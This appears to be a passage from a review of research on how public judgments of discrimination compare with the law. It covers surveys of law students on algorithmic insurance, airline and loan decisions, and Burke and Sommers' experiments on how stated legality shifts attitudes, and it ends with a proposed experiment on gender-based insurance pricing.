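The everyday meaning of discrimination seems broader than the legal one in some cases and narrower in others. The public saw sexual harassment where judges did not, but the legal scholar Katie Eyer concluded in 2012 that most people decline to attribute a decision to discrimination even when there is substantial evidence of intent. McElhattan and colleagues' respondents were more willing to do so, perhaps because they could compare the two workers in the vignettes. Real employees rarely know what a colleague with the same record asked for and received.

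The effect of good evaluations suggests that people are more inclined to call a decision discrimination when the victim deserved better. The law does not make this distinction, since a weak employee has the same right as a strong one not to be denied a raise because of his race. But respondents may also have thought that a supervisor has reasons other than race to refuse a weak employee, even if a similar colleague got a raise.

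For many people, the word "discrimination" seems to imply a possible legal claim. McElhattan and colleagues also asked whether respondents would encourage the worker to see a lawyer if he were a friend. Details of the story and respondents' characteristics explained 5% of the variation in this advice, and adding each respondent's rating of discrimination raised the figure to 55%. Black respondents were the most willing to recommend a lawyer, even compared with others who saw as much discrimination.

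These surveys do not ask about lawful decisions based on a protected attribute, which would best show whether the public and legal meanings of "discrimination" match. For example, car insurers in the EU are allowed to charge people more because of their age. Someone who calls this discrimination may mean that it is illegal, that it is unfair, or only that the insurer treats age groups differently, so researchers would have to ask about all three.

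Researchers can also confuse everyday and legal terms. The Behavioural Insights Team used the word "gender" in its experiment on bank loans and acknowledged in a footnote that this was a mistake, because the Equality Act covers sex and gender reassignment instead. The wording probably didn't change how spectators understood the warning about men and women, but a study of what the law protects needs to use legal terms.

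### Law students and young lawyers on algorithms

If everyday and legal ideas differ, people with legal training might judge algorithms differently from other people. Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025), in *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, recruited 150 law students and young legal professionals through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Only 29% were working in the legal profession. The largest group, 66 people, came from South Africa, followed by 27 from the UK. They judged three scenarios on five-point scales:

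- A car insurer sets premiums using personal details and driving behaviour.
- An airline's system takes a passenger off an overbooked flight based on age, gender, marital status, number of children and whether the passenger belongs to a group. It moves Frank, who is 55, instead of Lisa, who is 35. Both are single and travelling alone.
- A system divides a $50,000 loan between two applicants after considering their gender, race and repayment rates.

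Half of the participants considered the insurer's information appropriate, but 46% considered the process unfair. Participants judged the airline more harshly, with 61% objecting to the information and 69% considering the process unfair. In their comments, 34 people mentioned the use of age and 32 mentioned the use of gender. Most objected, often because they considered these characteristics irrelevant to a flight, but some agreed that it was better to move an older man than a younger woman.

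The loan scenario had the same three outcomes as Saxena and colleagues' study: an equal split, a proportional split and the whole sum for one applicant. The system considered race and gender each time, which American lenders may not do. But participants' ratings of whether the information was appropriate and whether the process was fair changed significantly with the outcome. Participants rated the equal split as the most just and giving the whole sum to one applicant as the least just.

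People with legal training thus seem to have judged the same use of race partly by its result. But the scenarios also differed in how much information they gave. The proportional version gave a repayment rate, while many who commented on the equal split complained that they did not know the rates or the applicants' race and gender. This missing information may also explain why participants favoured an equal split, whereas Saxena and colleagues' participants, who knew the rates, generally preferred a proportional one.

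Kleanthous and Kasinidou designed the survey to repeat an earlier one with computer science students and recent graduates. They sorted written comments into the earlier survey's categories but had to add new ones for people with legal backgrounds, who called decisions unfair or discriminatory. Most software developers in an earlier study said their own team would be accountable if a system they built produced an unfair outcome. Participants with legal backgrounds tended to hold the company that owned or used the system accountable, which is closer to discrimination law, where claims are usually against the employer or lender.

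When asked to define a fair algorithm, 51 of the 150 participants mentioned bias or discrimination, the most common answer. Participants also named sensitive attributes as the main possible cause of unfairness in a system that ranks job applicants. These answers resemble discrimination law, but participants came from countries with different laws and did not say whether each practice was legal. The computer scientists they were compared with took a separate survey, so nationality or the year of the survey could explain some differences.

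### Telling people that discrimination is legal

Unlike these studies, *Reducing Prejudice Through Law* (Burke and Sommers, 2022) changed what people believed about the law, in three experiments with American Mechanical Turk workers.

In the first study, 123 people read about a planet inhabited by Fendles and Zorpies. Fendles often "gomp" Zorpies, who usually dislike it. Some participants read that gomping was illegal and that the legal system had punished a Fendle for it. Others read that gomping was legal and that the Fendle had not been punished. Participants rated the Zorpies' social status at 35 out of 100 when gomping was legal and 52 when it was illegal. Those who read that it was legal also considered gomping slightly more acceptable, but felt no differently about Zorpies. People evidently use the law to infer how a society regards a group, even one they have never heard of.

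The other two experiments, with 250 and 483 people, concerned American law. Participants read about Amy, a job applicant who tells an interviewer that she takes medication for depression. The company rejects her mainly because of her history of mental illness, and she sues. In one version the judge explains that such discrimination is illegal and she wins, and in the other it is legal and she loses. The first version is closer to actual law, since federal disability law forbids such discrimination in many cases.

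Burke and Sommers chose depression because people would believe either that the law let employers discriminate against workers who have it or that the law prohibited this. In pilot tests, most participants did not believe that an employer could lawfully discriminate against a religious minority. They were equally unwilling to believe that the law might protect sex offenders.

The stories changed what people believed about the law. In the second experiment, participants rated their agreement that such discrimination is illegal at an average of 5.0 out of 7 if they read that Amy won, and 2.5 if they read that she lost. Burke and Sommers also say that people think an employer is more likely to be punished when discrimination is illegal, but the questions they describe were about whether the company should be punished, not whether it would be. The evidence is therefore clearer about what people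 thought the employer was allowed to do than about what they expected to happen to it.

Changes in moral judgment depended on trust in the courts. The researchers measured this trust with 14 questions, such as whether people should accept a judge's decision even if they think it is wrong. The table shows how answers changed when participants read that the discrimination was legal instead of illegal. High and low trust mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

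| What changed | High trust, 250 people | Low trust, 250 people | High trust, 483 people | Low trust, 483 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for discrimination (points on a seven-point scale) | +1.59 | +0.31 (not significant) | +1.22 | +0.16 (not significant) |
| Belief that most Americans support it (points on a seven-point scale) | +0.85 | +0.21 (not significant) | +0.87 | −0.42 |
| Warmth towards people with depression (standard deviations) | −0.46 | +0.39 | −0.28 | +0.29 |

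People who trusted the courts were much more supportive of the discrimination when they believed it was legal. The support scale combined moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to reject someone for a history of mental illness, with questions about what the law should be and who should have won the case. Someone who thinks judges should apply the existing law could change her answer about who should have won without changing her moral view. The published results do not show how much each kind of question contributed.

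Attitudes to people with depression changed less. People who trusted the courts felt colder towards them when discrimination was legal, while people who distrusted the courts felt warmer. Burke and Sommers suggest that the distrustful group may sympathise with people the law fails to protect. For someone with average trust in the courts, their model implies almost no change in attitude but an increase of about 0.7 to 0.95 points in support for discrimination. Learning whether discrimination was legal therefore affected judgments of the practice more consistently than feelings about the people it harms.

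In the last experiment, Burke and Sommers separately measured participants' tendency to give respectable answers, and it did not explain the pattern involving trust in the courts. They had also registered their prediction about trust in advance, which makes a chance result less likely. But they measured trust without varying it, so something else that goes with trust could be responsible. They warn that opinions about race may be harder to change because they are more closely tied to politics.

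### Why law and opinion may agree

Public judgments can match the law because the law shapes opinion, because opinion shapes the law, or because both rest on the same reasons.

Burke and Sommers describe several ways law could shape opinion. People may assume that a law reflects what most others think. They may regard judges as experts on right and wrong, or believe they should follow the law because it is the law. The experiments with Amy fit all these explanations. People who trusted the courts thought discrimination was more popular when they read that it was legal, but this belief could be a cause of their own support or another effect of reading about the ruling.

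An older study found a similar effect for positive action. According to Burke and Sommers, Paul Sniderman and Thomas Piazza asked Americans in *The Scar of Race* (1993) about reserving some federal contracts for minorities. Most supported the policy when told that it was already the law, but most opposed it when they were not told this. The policy gave preference by group, so the result is some of the best evidence that stating the law can change opinions about the use of race. Legal information can also affect behaviour. In a 2013 experiment, 229 people interviewed a gay or lesbian job applicant. Those who believed that local law banned discrimination by sexual orientation held longer interviews and showed fewer signs of anxiety.

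Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether laws change attitudes or follow them. Between 2005 and 2016, prejudice against gay and lesbian people fell faster in American states that had recently legalised same-sex marriage. The law may have changed attitudes there, or legislators and judges may have responded to attitudes that were already changing. The EU's ban on gender-based insurance premiums is unlikely to be a simple response to voters, because a court imposed it.

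Law and opinion can also agree without either influencing the other. American employers can defend a test with unequal results by showing that it is job-related. Similarly, respondents in the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues mostly accepted the use of information they considered relevant. A respondent who knew no employment law could reject an irrelevant test for the same reason a judge would. She would then keep her opinion if the law changed, but might change it if she learned that the test was relevant.

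### An experiment that varies only the law

To find out whether legality itself affects judgments of fairness, researchers would need to describe the same algorithm and outcome to everyone and change only what they say about the law. American car insurance would suit this well because some states allow pricing by gender and others forbid it, so researchers could believably tell participants either one without deceiving them. Participants could read that an insurer's algorithm charges a 20-year-old man $300 a year more than a woman of the same age with the same car and driving record, because young men have more accidents. Some would also read that the driver's state allows this, others that the state forbids it, and a control group would read nothing about the law.

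Participants should rate the fairness of the premium before answering questions about the law, which could reveal the purpose of the study. They would then say, in separate answers, whether they think the practice is legal, whether it should be, and how likely the insurer is to be punished, because Burke and Sommers' scale mixes these judgments. Half of the participants could answer questions about trust in the courts at the start and half at the end, as in Burke and Sommers' last experiment, to check that the order makes no difference.

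An insurer that charges men more in a state that forbids it is breaking the law, and participants might condemn it for that alone while still considering the price fair. Another version could describe a state that banned the practice after the insurer had sold the policy. Participants would then know that the state disapproves, but the insurer would have done nothing illegal. If they rated the premium as less fair in this version too, the law would have changed their view of the practice itself.

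Comparing an unlawful use in hiring with a lawful one in insurance would be less informative, because people may judge the two settings differently for other reasons. Lima and colleagues' participants considered bail decisions in general even less fair than hiring decisions, before any mention of an algorithm. Race would also be difficult to study this way, since probably few Americans would believe that an employer may legally reject applicants for being Black. Positive action is more promising, because many people are unsure what the law allows.

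Researchers would need about 200 people per version of the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, the size of the smaller effect on attitudes among Burke and Sommers' high-trust participants. They would need many more to compare people who trust the courts with people who don't. They could also vary whether gender improves the insurer's predictions. If that changed the fairness ratings and the stated law did not, people who agree with the law on insurance would probably be doing so for reasons other than the law itself.
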